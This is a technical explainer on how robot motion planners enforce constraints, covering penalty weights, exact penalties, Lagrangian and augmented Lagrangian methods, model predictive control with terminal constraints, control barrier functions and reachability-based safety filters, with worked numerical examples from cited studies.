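If a weight w on all time in the zone replaces the constraint, no value of w makes the planner choose B, because B costs less than A only if w is above 1.5 and less than C only if w is below 1. When w is below 1.25, the planner takes A, which breaks the rule. When w is above 1.25, it takes C, which is two seconds longer than necessary. At exactly 1.25, A and C both cost 15 and B costs 15.5.

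Each path can be drawn as a point on a graph, with time in the zone on the horizontal axis and travel time on the vertical axis. Minimising a weighted sum can only find points on the lower edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. At 2 s in the zone, the straight line from A to C is at 12.5 s of travel. B is above that line at 13 s, so no weight selects it. If B took 12 s, it would be on the lower edge, and any weight between 1 and 1.5 would select it. But a designer who doesn't already know the available paths can't tell whether such a weight exists.

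Penalising only the time beyond 2 s solves the problem. B and C then incur no penalty, and the planner selects B for any weight w above 1.5. The threshold is 1.5 because A saves 3 s of travel relative to B but exceeds the 2 s limit by 2 s.

In the earlier two-room example, the rule was never to come within 1 m of the person. The limit on time spent within 1 m was zero, so all of that time was excess, and the two kinds of penalty were the same. This is why a large enough weight always produced the detour.

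### Minimising cos x

Ramirez and colleagues write about training neural networks, but their example applies to any optimiser. The problem is:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

Here ε is a limit between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the constraint allows, x* = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x* is π/6, or about 0.52, and cos x* is about 0.87.

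The version with a fixed weight c is:

minimise cos x + c sin x

No value of c gives x*, because this function is concave on the interval and so has its minimum at one end. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the constraint but has the worst possible value of cos x. If c is exactly 1, both ends are minima.

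Optimisation theory supplies a natural candidate for c, the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how quickly the best achievable cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. In this problem it is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 when ε = 0.5. With c set to that value, the weighted sum has zero slope at x*, as it would at a minimum, but x* is the top of the arch, so the correct solution has the highest cost in the interval.

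Penalising only the excess of sin x over ε works here too. With ε = 0.5, the penalised cost has its minimum at x* for every c above √3, or about 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism, because they regard them as a sound way to solve a constrained problem.

A weight on the whole quantity can succeed when the problem is convex, which roughly means that the cost curves upwards and any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Even then, the weight has to be right. Minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1, but replacing the constraint with an added cost of wx gives x = 1 only when w is exactly 2. A weight of 1 gives 1.5, which violates the constraint, and a weight of 3 gives 0.5, which is further below the limit than necessary. A penalty on only the excess over 1 gives x = 1 for any weight of 2 or more. Motion planning is rarely convex.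 For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths may go through it.

### Exact penalties

A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one at some finite weight. Whether a penalty on constraint violation is exact depends on its shape.

Suppose the robot in the hall can also take any path between A and B, and each second of excess saves 1.5 s of travel. Write e for the excess. With a penalty proportional to e, the cost is:

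13 − 1.5e + we

The cost is lowest at e = 0 whenever w is above 1.5, so the robot obeys the rule completely. With a penalty on the square of the excess, the cost is:

13 − 1.5e + we²

With the squared penalty, the minimum is at e = 0.75/w, if this is at most 2. A weight of 10 gives an excess of 0.075 s and a weight of 100 gives 0.0075 s, but no finite weight gives zero. The penalty is almost flat near the limit, so the first fraction of a second of excess adds very little penalty, while the robot still saves travel time at the full rate.

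Squared penalties are popular because they are smooth, which suits gradient-based optimisers. The small violation they leave may not matter if the designer tightens the limit to allow for it. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, compared the two penalty shapes in a simulated driving planner. Squared penalties led to more violations of comfort rules, but there was no detectable difference for safety rules.

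### A penalty for failure

Massiani and colleagues' result concerns failures that a robot must never reach, such as falling down a flight of stairs. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, so each command in each state has exactly one outcome. They also assume that rewards are bounded and that failure is absorbing, so a robot that has failed stays failed. Once failure is unavoidable, they assume it happens within some fixed time T.

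The controller earns its usual reward and pays a one-off penalty p if it fails. Rewards and penalties t seconds in the future count for e^(−t/τ) of their face value, where τ sets how far ahead the controller effectively looks. The theorem states that there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every p above p*, every optimal controller for the penalised task has two properties:

- It never fails from any state in which failure is avoidable.
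- It earns as much reward as the best controller that never fails.

They call the resulting value function, which gives the highest total that a controller can earn from each state, a safe value function.

The proof compares safe states with doomed ones. A state is safe if some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever (the safe states make up the viability kernel), and otherwise it is doomed. A controller that stays among safe states never pays the penalty, so its total doesn't depend on p. From a doomed state, the robot can collect reward at a rate of at most R for at most T seconds before it pays. Its total is therefore no more than:

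Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − p e^(−T/τ)

Let V be the lowest total that the best safe controller earns from any safe state. Once p is large enough to push the expression above below V, moving from a safe state to a doomed one is always a mistake. Rearranging gives a sufficient penalty:

p* = (Rτ − V) e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Raising the penalty p further makes the doomed states worse and leaves the safe ones unchanged, so it does not harm the optimal behaviour.

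Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. A badly designed reward function gives it −1 per second while it drives along the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per second while it is falling off the near end. In one of their settings, the drive takes 5 s, the fall takes 1 s and τ is 1 s. Then R is 1, V is about −0.99, and p* is about 4.4. If the penalty is below p*, a robot at the edge does better by falling. If the fall took 5 s instead, p* would be about 295, because the controller would heavily discount a penalty that arrived so late.

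*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a simpler argument that needs only the range of the rewards. This version deducts C at every step after a failure. If an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, its total is at most what the robot would get from H steps at the highest reward followed by −C for ever. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward for ever. The safe action is therefore better when:

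C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, a failure that takes up to 10 steps requires a penalty C of about 1.9, and one that takes up to 50 steps requires about 193. A designer can reduce the required penalty by applying it at the first sign that failure is unavoidable, for example when a walking robot tips too far to recover but before it hits the floor.

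The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for being at rest at its target distance, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, since the satellite could collect reward while passing through on its way to a failure. Discouraging high speeds and thruster use raised the required penalty to 136, because a satellite close to failure may need both to recover.

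### Why designers can't simply choose an enormous penalty

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient penalty exists, but a designer usually can't calculate it. The formula requires the lowest value of the constrained task, which is part of the solution the designer is looking for. It also requires the time to failure, and the boundary between safe and doomed states is rarely known accurately.

Choosing a huge penalty to be sure it is sufficient creates other problems. The theorem describes an optimum, which a learning algorithm has to find by trial and error. A huge penalty can discourage a robot from exploring, as Knox and colleagues noted about cars that learn never to move. It can also make the problem ill-conditioned, so that small numerical errors have large effects on the answer. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

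Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. The proof relies on the penalty lowering the value of doomed states without affecting safe ones. When a network estimates values, it generalises between similar states, so a heavy penalty just beyond the edge of the shelf can lower its estimate for the shelf. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

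The time limit T is also a stronger assumption than it appears, because many standard models with smooth dynamics have doomed states from which failure can take arbitrarily long. In a common model of walking, a robot that can't avoid falling may take any number of steps first. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are inaccurate near the boundary, because experiments and more detailed calculations suggest that a walker that can recover at all can stop within about two steps.

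### When chance plays a part

If the robot's wheels can slip or a person can move unpredictably, there may be no controller that is certain to avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold if the robot can stay safe whatever disturbance occurs. If it can't, no controller can satisfy a constraint that requires zero risk.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defines a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure, even if that probability is above zero. The penalty needed to produce such a policy depends on how much the cautious choice reduces the risk. Suppose a wide path past a staircase takes 10 s longer than a narrow one and lowers the chance of a fall from 2% to 1%. If cost is measured in seconds, the planner takes the wide path only when the penalty for falling exceeds 10/0.01, or 1,000 s. If the wide path lowered the chance only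 from 1.1% to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 s.

Their general bound has the same form. The penalty must be at least as severe as the worst ordinary reward, and must also exceed:

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy takes to finish the task from any starting point. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that changing the policy makes to the probability of ending safely. As the outcome depends less on the robot's choices, C approaches zero and the required penalty grows without limit. If a robot can lower its risk in ever smaller steps, for instance by driving slightly slower, there may be no finite penalty that achieves the lowest risk.

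Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any penalty below their bound makes the optimal policy unsafe. That can't be true in general, because a robot whose fastest route is also its safest needs no penalty. Their bound is better read as sufficient for safety but not necessary.

In practice, their algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values the robot has estimated so far, instead of measuring D or C, and updates it during training. They tested this on a Safety Gym task in which hitting a hazard ended the attempt. The algorithm failed far less often than two constrained methods with their cost limits set to zero, but earned less reward. They also varied the penalty by hand in a grid world with a patch of lava. As expected, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The method covers only failures that end the task, and it treats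 all of them as equally bad.

### Letting the weight change

The Lagrangian methods described earlier adjust the weight instead of fixing it. After each improvement to the plan or policy, they update the multiplier λ, which usually starts at zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − d))

Here g is the measured quantity, d is its limit and η is a step size. When η is zero, the weight stays fixed.

In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, and 15 of them hit the target. The Lagrangian method's accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search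 might have found a suitable weight, but a step size is easier to choose because it affects how the algorithm searches without changing the limit.

However, the basic method still minimises a weighted sum at every step, so it can't select a solution that doesn't minimise such a sum for any weight. Suppose the robot in the hall updates λ after every trip with η = 0.1. λ starts at zero and the robot takes path A, which is 2 s over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2. After seven such trips λ is 1.4 and the robot switches to C, which is 2 s under the limit. λ then falls to 1.2 and the robot returns to A. From then on it alternates between A and C and never takes B.

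Whether this is a failure depends on what the rule means. Taking A on half the trips and C on the other half gives an average of 2 s in the zone and 12.5 s of travel, which is faster than B. If the rule limits the average, as in a constrained Markov decision process, alternating is better than taking B. If the rule applies to each trip, the robot breaks it on every second trip.

The augmented Lagrangian method can find B. It adds a squared term to the weighted one, so in its simplest form the cost is:

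travel time + λ(g − d) + (ρ/2)(g − d)²

With λ = 1.25 and ρ = 0.5, A and C both cost 13.5 while B costs 13. The robot takes B, which is exactly at the limit, so λ stops changing. The squared term also removes the arch in the cosine problem. With ε = 0.5, any ρ above about 1.54 turns x* from a maximum into a local minimum. The solution doesn't overshoot the limit, as it would with a squared penalty alone, because λ supplies the slope that the squared penalty lacks there. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain Lagrangian method doesn't converge on the cosine problem, but that a method equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian found x* at every limit they tested.

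Oscillation is also a problem in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the multiplier lags behind the policy. It stays too low while the robot's behaviour becomes less safe, then rises so far that the robot becomes overcautious. A single multiplier also gives safety the same weight everywhere, although a robot needs more caution next to a staircase than in an empty corridor. To enforce a limit in every state, designers can train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each one. But the network tends to spread high multipliers to safe states near a hazard, which makes the oscillations worse. Zhang and colleagues added a squared term and trained the network towards calculated target values. In their experiments, this made training steadier and gave better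 safety and higher reward than existing methods.

### A patrol that no weighting describes

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the limits do apply to averages. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base, it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One optimal policy chooses each of the two available actions with equal probability, so the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

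Suppose the robot instead gets a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, so the two sites can't each get a third of its time. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy is to stay at that site forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every place gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, including one that never visits the second site. No weighting makes the robot prefer the patrol the designer wants.

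Massiani and colleagues found the same difficulty with a nonzero limit on the risk of failure. In their example, the best policy takes a risky action with 10% probability. The robot always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good. Their guarantee therefore covers only constraints that allow no failures.

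These examples are surprising because of strong duality, the theorem that the weighted problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one when the multipliers are chosen correctly. The theorem holds for the patrol, where the correct multipliers are both 1, but knowing them does not help in choosing a policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by treating the multipliers as part of the robot's state. During training, the robot learns what to do for many different combinations of multipliers. When it is working, it keeps updating them from its own record:

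λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (recent share of time at site i − required share))

A neglected site's multiplier grows until the robot goes there, so it tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on that site's required time. Changing the multipliers over time produces a good patrol, which no single set of them can do. The long-run averages provably meet every requirement with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all with room to spare. The average reward comes within a fixed amount of the optimum, and a smaller η reduces that amount. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

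The guarantee suits patrolling, where a robot can make up for neglecting a site by visiting it later, but not collision avoidance, because later caution can't undo a collision.

### Weights that reproduce a strict ranking

Designers also use weights to rank rules, typically by making each weight much larger than the next. Hajieghrary and colleagues studied when this gives the same result as a lexicographic ordering. In their driving planner, safety rules come before legal rules, legal rules before comfort, and comfort before performance. The exact method solves four problems in sequence. It minimises safety violations, then minimises legal violations without giving up any of that safety, and so on. A weighted sum needs only one calculation:

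minimise J + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃

J is the performance cost and each V is the total violation at one level. Let V₁*, V₂*, V₃* and J* be the results of the exact method. The ranked solution minimises the weighted sum if and only if every possible trajectory satisfies:

(J − J*) + w₁(V₁ − V₁*) + w₂(V₂ − V₂*) + w₃(V₃ − V₃*) ≥ 0

Weights are valid when no trajectory's weighted gains over the ranked solution at some levels exceed its weighted losses at the others. In a convex problem, a planner can check this from the slopes at the ranked solution. If the rules are also linear and each penalty is proportional to the size of the violation, the valid weights form a region with flat sides, and a linear program can test whether given weights lie inside it. If a rule prevents the planner from performing better, no finite weight on a squared penalty will enforce that rule exactly.

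One of their examples has two variables between 0 and 10. The more important rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8, the less important one is z₁ ≤ 3, and the performance cost is −2z₁ − z₂. The ranked solution is z₁ = 3, z₂ = 5. Increasing z₂ by one unit lowers the performance cost by 1 and breaks the first rule by 1. Exchanging a unit of z₂ for a unit of z₁ also lowers it by 1 and breaks the second rule by 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ therefore each need to be at least 1, but the more important rule doesn't need the larger weight because the robot can obey both. The ratio of the weights matters when rules conflict. If avoiding one unit of violation of the more important rule causes five units of violation of the less important one, the more important rule's weight has to be at least five times the other.

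On recorded driving data, the researchers found certified weights for 11 of 14 types of situation. In nine of the 11, the weights at the centre of the valid region were nearly equal or had a ratio of about 2:1:1, while the planner's usual weights had a ratio of 100:10:1. In two of the audited situations, the comfort weight had to be at least 89, but the usual setting was 10.

However, the certificates didn't stay valid for long, because a planner solves a new problem at every step and the valid region moves as different rules come into play. No single set of weights was valid at all the sampled moments of any drive. In one drive that the researchers examined every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step, and none lasted longer than 0.3 s. The mathematics also assumes convexity, which holds only approximately for a turning car, after the planner replaces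 the car's motion with a linear approximation.

Recalculating the weights at every step would be pointless, because the calculation starts from the ranked solution that the weights were supposed to replace. The researchers instead used fixed weights with a monitor that switched to the exact method when the pattern of broken rules changed. The monitor detected 55% of the cases in which the weights stopped being valid. This combined approach used the exact method on 35% of steps and took a median of 6.1 s per step, compared with 1.1 s for weights alone and 10.9 s for the exact method throughout. All three were unoptimised prototypes and far too slow for a planner that has to produce a new plan ten times a second.

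## How does a planner enforce a constraint, and what does that guarantee?

A planner enforces a hard constraint either by leaving forbidden movements out of its search or by correcting a command before it reaches the motors. Either method can guarantee that the robot never breaks the constraint, but only if the robot always has a safe command available and the software finds it in time. A collision can become unavoidable well before the robot touches anything, so forbidding collisions alone isn't enough.

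### Removing forbidden cells and samples

The simplest method is to exclude forbidden options from the search, which suits planners that search a finite set of options. A grid planner divides the floor into cells and looks for the lowest-cost route between two of them, leaving out any forbidden cell. The construction-site planner described earlier keeps the robot out of hard zones this way. If the destination is inside a hard zone, the planner reports that the task is infeasible.

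This method needs a map, the robot's position, and the place and time of every forbidden zone. Ali Pour and colleagues take the zones from building drawings and work schedules. A language model then scores each soft zone against the site's safety rules, and the planner treats any zone that scores 0.7 or more as hard. In tests on recorded data, using the schedule eliminated all entries into hard zones. This result follows almost automatically from how the search works, and it assumes that the zones are correctly placed on the map. On the three construction floors, the typical error in aligning the drawings with the robot's map was 0.28 to 0.39 m.

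Planners that draw candidate movements at random can discard the ones that break a constraint, but this works badly when nearly all of them do. The planner in *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (He, Shaoul and Li, 2026) starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a trajectory by averaging many candidates, giving better ones more weight. A discarded candidate would have zero weight and so give no information about how to improve the trajectory. The planner therefore corrects each unsafe command to a nearby safe one instead of discarding the candidate.

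### Constraints inside model predictive control

A map of positions says nothing about speed or force. Model predictive control can include both, because it plans commands as well as positions. At each replanning step it solves:

minimise the total cost over the next N steps

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), commands within the motors' limits, and l(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step

Here l is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the robot's radius. Most such problems are not convex, so a common type of solver replaces the cost and constraints with simpler approximations around its current guess, solves the resulting problem, and repeats from the improved guess. The planner needs an accurate dynamics model and a formula for the margin, and it must finish computing before the next command is due.

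The constraint applies only at the steps the planner checks. A robot moving at 2 m/s with steps 0.4 s apart travels 0.8 m between checks, so its plan could pass through a thin barrier. Designers can prevent this with shorter steps or enlarged obstacles. A harder problem is that the constraint applies only up to the plan's last step, N, and the robot will still be moving afterwards.

### A robot 1.5 m from a wall

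Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its stopping distance, v²/2b for speed v and maximum braking b, is 2 m. If the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, it has not yet broken a constraint, but it has no safe action left. Even with full braking, it hits the wall one second later at 1 m/s.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A planner therefore has to avoid these doomed states as well as the failure itself, and keep the robot in the viability kernel, where it can still avoid failure for ever. For the robot and the wall, a state is in the kernel when:

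distance ≥ speed²/2

The robot therefore has to be at least 0.5 m away at 1 m/s, 2 m away at 2 m/s and 4.5 m away at 3 m/s.

A planner with a short horizon can leave the kernel without breaking any of its own constraints. Suppose it plans one second ahead and its cost function favours speed. When the robot is 2 m from the wall, it can continue at 2 m/s for a full second before reaching it, so the planner does not brake, even though this is the last point at which full braking would stop the robot in time. Each later plan brakes only enough to avoid the wall for another second, until no plan can do even that. With a two-second horizon, the planner would have started braking in time, because a robot moving at 2 m/s takes two seconds to stop.

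Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a car that could brake at up to 10 m/s² and a cost function that discouraged hard braking. When the planner applied the collision constraint only a few 0.1 s steps ahead, some cars crashed from states in which they could have stopped. With ten steps, the states from which the planner avoided a crash almost matched the viability kernel.

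A planner is recursively feasible if having a feasible plan now ensures that it will have one each time it replans. The usual way to achieve this without a very long horizon is a terminal constraint, an extra condition on the last state of each plan. The simplest requires the robot to be stationary in that state, but with a one-second horizon this would limit the robot in the example to 1 m/s, even in an empty hall. Requiring the last state to be in the viability kernel is less restrictive, because the robot can still be moving if it has room to stop.

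Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* that this second condition gives recursive feasibility. Suppose the robot has a plan that ends in the kernel and carries out the first command. The rest of the plan is still valid but one step too short. Its last state is in the kernel, so by definition some command keeps the robot there for another step. Adding that command produces a feasible plan of full length, and the same argument applies at the next step.

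The guarantee holds even if the planner stops early with a feasible plan that doesn't have the lowest possible cost, provided that the robot arrives where the model predicted and the planner has the kernel available.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function keeps a robot inside a safe set by restricting only the next command. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to work by Ames and others in 2014. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the version in which a controller solves a small optimisation problem at each step.

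The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes when the robot applies command u. The command must satisfy:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

The constant α is positive. Far from the edge of the set, h is large and can fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero, so it cannot fall. If the robot starts in the set and its commands always satisfy this inequality, it stays there, a property called forward invariance.

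The planner proposes a command u_plan without having to consider safety. The controller then solves the following problem, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives as the standard filter:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x) and u within the motors' limits

The solution is the permitted command closest to the proposed one. For many robots, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so finding that solution is a quadratic program, a type of problem computers solve quickly.

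For the robot and the wall, let d be the distance, v the speed and b the braking. A suitable function is h = d − v²/2, the distance left over after a full stop. Its rate of change is −v + vb, so the inequality becomes:

b ≥ 1 − αh/v

Suppose α is 1 and the planner always proposes to continue at 2 m/s without braking. The controller changes the command as follows:

| Distance to wall | h | Braking required |
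|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 | none |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 | 1.25 m/s², more than the brakes can supply |

With α = 2, the controller wouldn't intervene until the robot was 3 m away. A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer but makes it brake harder near the wall.

The calculation requires the robot's current state, its dynamics and a suitable h, but no prediction over a long horizon. Finding h is the difficult part. Kim (2026), *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function that only describes the intended safe set a candidate. It becomes a valid control barrier function only when someone has shown that the robot's real motors can satisfy the inequality throughout the set.

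A designer might, for example, limit the robot's speed v to k times its distance d from the wall, so that h = kd − v. A robot at this limit has to brake at kv to stay within it. With k = 1, a robot moving at 2 m/s would need to brake at 2 m/s², twice its maximum, so h is only a candidate at that speed. With k = 0.5, it would need to brake at 1 m/s², so the rule is valid up to 2 m/s. But at that speed the robot has to be at least 4 m from the wall, which is twice its stopping distance.

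Using the distance alone, h = d, fails for a different reason. The rate of change of h is then −v, which doesn't contain the braking command, so the controller can't use the inequality to choose one. This h works for a robot whose command sets its speed directly, because such a robot can stop at once. Kim points out that some published demonstrations use robots of this kind, for which an ordinary distance constraint would also have prevented collisions. These demonstrations are therefore weak evidence about robots that need time to brake.

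Barrier functions that are each valid alone can also require incompatible commands when used together. For robots with linear dynamics, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where the optimisation will have a solution.

Planners can apply the same inequality while they search. He and colleagues use a version for discrete steps:

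h(next state) ≥ (1 − γΔt) × h(current state)

Here γ limits how quickly the margin may shrink and Δt is the length of a step. If γΔt is 0.1, the robot can use at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step. A planner can also discard any sample that breaks the inequality, but Kim notes that if h is too conservative, the planner may then report that no route exists when there is one.

### Safety filters based on reachability

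The controller that solves the quadratic program is one kind of safety filter, a component that checks each proposed command and replaces any that would break a constraint. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates the command and an intervention that supplies a safe one. A designer can add a filter to an existing planner, including a learned one, without changing the planner's cost function.

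Reachability analysis is a way to calculate the viability kernel itself instead of guessing a suitable h. It assigns each state a value:

V(x) = the largest smallest margin that any sequence of commands can achieve from x

The calculation finds the smallest value that the margin l reaches under each sequence of commands, and V is the largest of these minimums. If V is zero or more, the robot can stay safe for ever. When the robot is 1.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, V is −0.5, because the robot needs 2 m to stop even with full braking.

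A computer can find V without trying every sequence, by repeatedly applying the rule:

V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the best V that one command can reach from x

Once the values stop changing, the filter accepts the planner's commands while V is well above zero and replaces them with the safest command when V approaches zero. Calculating V requires the dynamics, all the constraints and, if the surroundings can disturb the robot, a bound on the disturbances.

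It also needs a lot of computation. With 100 values per variable, a grid covering the robot's distance from the wall and its speed has 10,000 states. A seven-jointed arm has 14 variables, seven positions and seven speeds, so its grid would have 10²⁸ states. Wang and colleagues say grids are practical only below about six variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, but errors in the network can make an unsafe state look safe.

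Another option is to base the filter on an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that do this. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates what would happen if the robot followed the planner for one more control interval and then started the manoeuvre. If the simulated robot stays safe and reaches a state where it can remain, such as standing still in a clear area, the filter accepts the planner's command. Otherwise it starts the manoeuvre immediately. The designer needs a reliable manoeuvre and a set of safe final states, but not the whole kernel.

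These filters can interrupt a safe plan. Suppose a robot is about to cross a cart's path and has plenty of time to do so. Braking one interval from now would leave it in the cart's path, so model predictive shielding stops it before it crosses. A filter called gatekeeper tests a range of later times to start braking. It can find that braking after the crossing is safe and let the robot continue. Kim and colleagues prove that whenever model predictive shielding leaves the planner's command unchanged, gatekeeper can do so too.

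Some filters for uncertain surroundings offer only a statistical guarantee. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a learned filter for robots that infer what other agents intend. Its guarantee covers the distribution of situations used to test it and may fail if the robot's behaviour changes how those agents act.

### Hard constraints that are weaker in practice

In the two-room example, a limit on average cost allowed some crossings that broke the rule, and such a limit can also permit rare but serious violations. Suppose a delivery robot may average at most 0.1 joules of collision energy per trip. A 50 kg robot moving at 2 m/s has 100 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits someone at full speed on one trip in 1,000, transfers all of that energy, and touches nothing on the other 999 trips, its average is exactly 0.1 joules, which meets the limit. At 100 trips a day,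 that would mean a full-speed collision about every ten days. A robot that nudged a door with 0.1 joules on every trip would have the same average. A constraint on every state, such as "never touch anything", would rule out both behaviors.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 460 steps into a trip counts for about 1% as much as one at the start. Setting the limit to zero closes both loopholes in theory, but trial runs cannot confirm that the true average is zero. After 1,000 trips without a collision, a collision rate as high as 0.3%, three times the rate in the example, is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level. Kim says robot demonstrations typically involve only 10 to 100 trials.

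Sometimes the constraint in a paper's equations becomes a penalty in its software. Sombolestan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hierarchical Adaptive Motion Planning with Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, designed a planner for teams of four-legged robots that push heavy objects together. They write the requirement to avoid obstacles as a set of control barrier inequalities and say that these guarantee safety. To make the problem easier to solve, they then replace every inequality h ≥ 0 with a relaxed barrier, which they add to the cost:

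- −ρ ln h, if h is at least ε
- (ρ/2)[((h − 2ε)/ε)² − 1] − ρ ln ε, if h is below ε

An ordinary logarithmic barrier rises to infinity as h approaches zero, so an optimiser that starts on the safe side never crosses the limit. The relaxed version changes to a parabola near the limit and stays finite beyond it. With the settings for obstacle avoidance, ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, the barrier adds about 1.75 to the cost at the limit and 3.75 when h is −0.5. Reductions elsewhere in the cost can outweigh these amounts, as with any soft penalty, so the relaxed barrier doesn't provide the guarantee that the original inequalities would. It was still useful in the reported trials, where the robots avoided the obstacles but hit one when the researchers removed the terms that protected the robots themselves.

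A planner that treats its constraints as hard can still return a plan that violates them. Many solvers start from a guess that violates some constraints and reduce the violation over several iterations. If time runs out, the robot may have to follow an unfinished plan. When the problem isn't convex, the solver can also get stuck at a point where no small change reduces the violation, even when a feasible plan exists.

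### Safety rates for a planner with a terminal constraint

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the theory still holds despite these difficulties. They simulated a seven-jointed arm with weakened motors that had to carry a heavy load past an obstacle. A neural network approximated V, and each plan had to end in a state that the network rated as safe. They compared this planner with ordinary model predictive control, which had the same obstacle constraint but no terminal constraint, and with ordinary model predictive control plus a safety filter based on the same network. The table shows the share of 100 runs that had no collision.

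| Planning horizon | No terminal constraint | With terminal constraint | With safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 s | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.32 s | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 0.40 s | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.48 s | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.60 s | 84% | 88% | 82% |

The terminal constraint helped most when the horizon was short, as the theory predicts. At horizons of 0.4 s and longer, its advantage over the ordinary planner was only 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 runs. The safety filter did at least as well as the terminal constraint at four of the five horizons. In runs without a collision, the planner with the terminal constraint kept slightly farther from the obstacle than the filter did, but took longer to compute each plan.

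This planner collided in 83 of 500 runs, although under the proof it should never collide if it starts in the kernel. In 72 of those runs, the solver failed to satisfy the terminal constraint before the collision, even though the network still rated the arm's state as safe. The network's values change abruptly between some states, which makes the constraint hard for the solver to satisfy. Wang and colleagues required V to be at least 0.05 instead of zero, to allow for errors in the network, but found that a larger buffer could make the problem harder to solve. They state that their system provides no formal safety guarantee.

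They also ran each method ten times on a real arm with a virtual obstacle. The planner with the terminal constraint avoided the obstacle in eight runs, the ordinary planner in three, and the safety filter in four. These results favour the terminal constraint more strongly than the simulation does, but ten runs each are too few to show that it is better than the filter.

### What the guarantee requires

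The guarantees from terminal constraints, barrier functions and reachability have the same logical form. Let S be a set of states. If all of the following are true, the robot never breaks the constraint:

- The robot starts in S.
- Every state in S meets the constraint.
- From every state in S, the robot's real motors can apply some command that keeps it in S, whatever disturbance occurs.
- At every decision, the controller finds such a command and applies it in time, and the robot also stays in S between decisions.

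S can be the viability kernel or any smaller set that meets these conditions. A smaller set is often easier to find, but it rules out some safe movements.

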